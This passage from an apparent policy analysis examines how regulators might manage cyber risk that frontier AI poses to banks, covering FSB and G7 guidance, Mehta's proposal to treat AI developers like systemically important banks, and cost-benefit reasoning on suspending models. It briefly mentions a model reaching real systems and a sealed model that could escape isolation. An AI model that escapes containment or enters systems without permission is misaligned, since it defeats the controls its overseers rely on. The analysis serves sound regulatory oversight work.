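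Most open-source software is under lighter rules. Volunteers who do not sell their code have almost no duties, and organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have some duties but cannot be fined. Parliament and the governments had good reason to spare them, since a volunteer who faced a large fine might stop maintaining the code. But banks depend heavily on this software, and many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were in it. Money and skilled help would probably do more than legal duties to get those flaws fixed faster.

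### The FSB, the G20 and the G7

In a letter published on 31 August, Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), told G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from frontier AI was the financial system's "most immediate concern". Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that Bailey wanted both financial firms and technology providers to prepare for disruption at many firms at once. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, notes that this put AI-driven attacks above every other threat to stability. The FSB could use the letter to direct ministers' attention to the problem, but it cannot give orders to technology companies or even banks.

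The FSB also proposed twelve sound practices for the use of AI in finance and was consulting on them when Bailey wrote to Parliament in July. One covers cyber and technology risk and includes early lessons from frontier models. The practices are mainly about how financial firms should adopt AI, so they would do little to control a developer whose model threatens a bank from outside. They would not be binding even once final, though a national supervisor could write them into its own rules.

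The G7 Cyber Expert Group is smaller, and its members can discuss sensitive matters more easily. Its guidance is also voluntary.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How authorities can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| UK critical third party regime | Nine companies, for certain services to finance | Directions, public criticism and bans |
| DORA oversight | 19 suppliers | Daily fines for withholding information, but only advice on how to run their services |
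| EU AI Act | Developers with general-purpose models on the EU market | Evaluations, fines and market restrictions |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU, fully from December 2027 | Fines and product withdrawals |
| ESRB warning | Nobody | Persuasion |
| FSB practices and G7 guidance | Nobody | Persuasion, unless national authorities adopt them |

Voluntary agreements still have practical uses. For example, two authorities can save time during an attack by agreeing in advance which of them will call a supplier. But a developer can ignore all the international documents in the table without breaking any law.

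### Treating AI developers like important banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments imposed stricter rules on banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system. Mehta proposes doing the same for AI developers through a new category, the "Systemically Important AI Institution". It would include developers whose failure or compromise would have serious consequences for the AI sector because of their models' abilities, the computing power they control or the number of other systems that depend on them.

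The proposal has two parts, both for models that developers use internally. First, developers and outside testers would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and similar findings to a public coordinator. The coordinator would send each report to specialists who have agreed in advance what to do. Second, riskier models would need larger safety buffers. These would consist of precautions such as more testing, outside audits or stricter isolation from other systems, rather than the capital that banks hold to absorb losses.

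One of Mehta's measures of risk, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), is

ECAR = C × A × R,

where C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A and R run from 0 to 1 and compare the model's autonomy and reach with the highest in the sector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 100 for two models. A widely used one with A = 0.5 and R = 0.8 scores 40. A more autonomous one that the developer keeps in a sealed network, with A = 1 and R = 0.02, scores only 2.

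That low score could be dangerously misleading if the model got out, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for very capable models. With a minimum of 0.2, the sealed model would score 20. But the result then depends heavily on the chosen minimum, and the measure covers only misbehavior by the model itself, which excludes a thief using it to rob a bank.

A second measure counts the hours experts have spent testing a model by attacking it, and gives more weight to independent testers with good access. Full access to the model's internal workings counts as 1 and ordinary use through the developer's service as 0.2, so 1,000 hours of ordinary use count as much as 200 hours with full access if the testers are equally independent. Mehta calls these weights illustrative, but they make it harder for a developer to present many hours of superficial testing as a thorough examination.

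The reporting system is the more convincing part for banks. If a coordinator had received the first report of a model getting into real systems this summer, it could have told other developers that week to check their test networks. It could also have warned bank supervisors, if they had been on its notification list.

The buffers are even harder to justify, because bank regulators can compare capital with decades of recorded losses, while nobody has comparable records for AI models. Even the rules for designating important financial firms change with politics. Mehta notes that the United States tightened its approach in 2023 and proposed reversing part of this in 2026.

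The plan would start as a voluntary trial because the two American agencies Mehta suggests as coordinators have no power to demand incident reports or enforce reporting rules. It would also need a different definition for finance, because a small developer might matter little to the AI sector but still have a model that could stop a settlement system.

### "Quick and dirty" answers, and the case for caution

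European authorities also face pressure to act faster with their existing powers. Clancy reported calls for them to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies (*European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, 3 December 2026).

The criticism of slow patching has some merit. The EU's overseers already have authority over several of the largest suppliers, and they could ask each one how long it took to fix its last 50 critical flaws. Publishing the average times would show banks which suppliers were slow, without requiring a new law or a test of any AI model. The overseers would need to adjust for the difficulty of the repairs, because otherwise a supplier could improve its average by fixing easy flaws first.

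Acting quickly makes most sense when an authority can easily correct its mistakes. The EU already has a framework for financial authorities to exchange information during a major cyber incident, but the ESRB thinks an effective response must also involve AI developers, software makers, security companies and open-source maintainers. The authorities could compile a list of emergency contacts at those organisations in a week, and errors in it would do little harm.

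Regulators have reason to be careful about ordering a company to withdraw a model or shut down a service. Such an order can do harm at once, as the US export-control order did to defenders in many countries in June. In Britain, a critical third party that follows a regulator's direction to protect financial stability is also normally immune from claims for damages. This lets the company obey quickly, but customers harmed by a mistaken direction may get no compensation from it.

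Suppose, with invented figures, that suspending a model costs defenders €20 million and prevents €50 million of damage if the model is dangerous. If p is the chance that it is dangerous, an immediate suspension makes sense when

50p > 20, so p > 40%.

Now suppose the authority can first demand test records that would settle the matter, at a cost of €100,000. It would suspend the model only if the records showed that it was dangerous, for a net gain of €30 million. The demand is worth making when

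30p > 0.1, so p > 0.33%.

An authority that knows very little should therefore use its powers to get information long before it uses those to forbid things. The records it gets may be incomplete, and waiting for them could do harm if an attack is already under way. A regulator that demands 10,000 pages nobody reads learns nothing and takes the developer's engineers away from their work.

New powers could also make banks less careful, because a bank might assume that a supplier is safe if regulators oversee it. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) makes clear that designating a supplier is not the same as authorising it, which is the approval a bank needs to operate. If one country's demands were much heavier than others', a developer might also release its next model there last, and that country's banks would have to wait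 for a tool that could help them find flaws in their systems.
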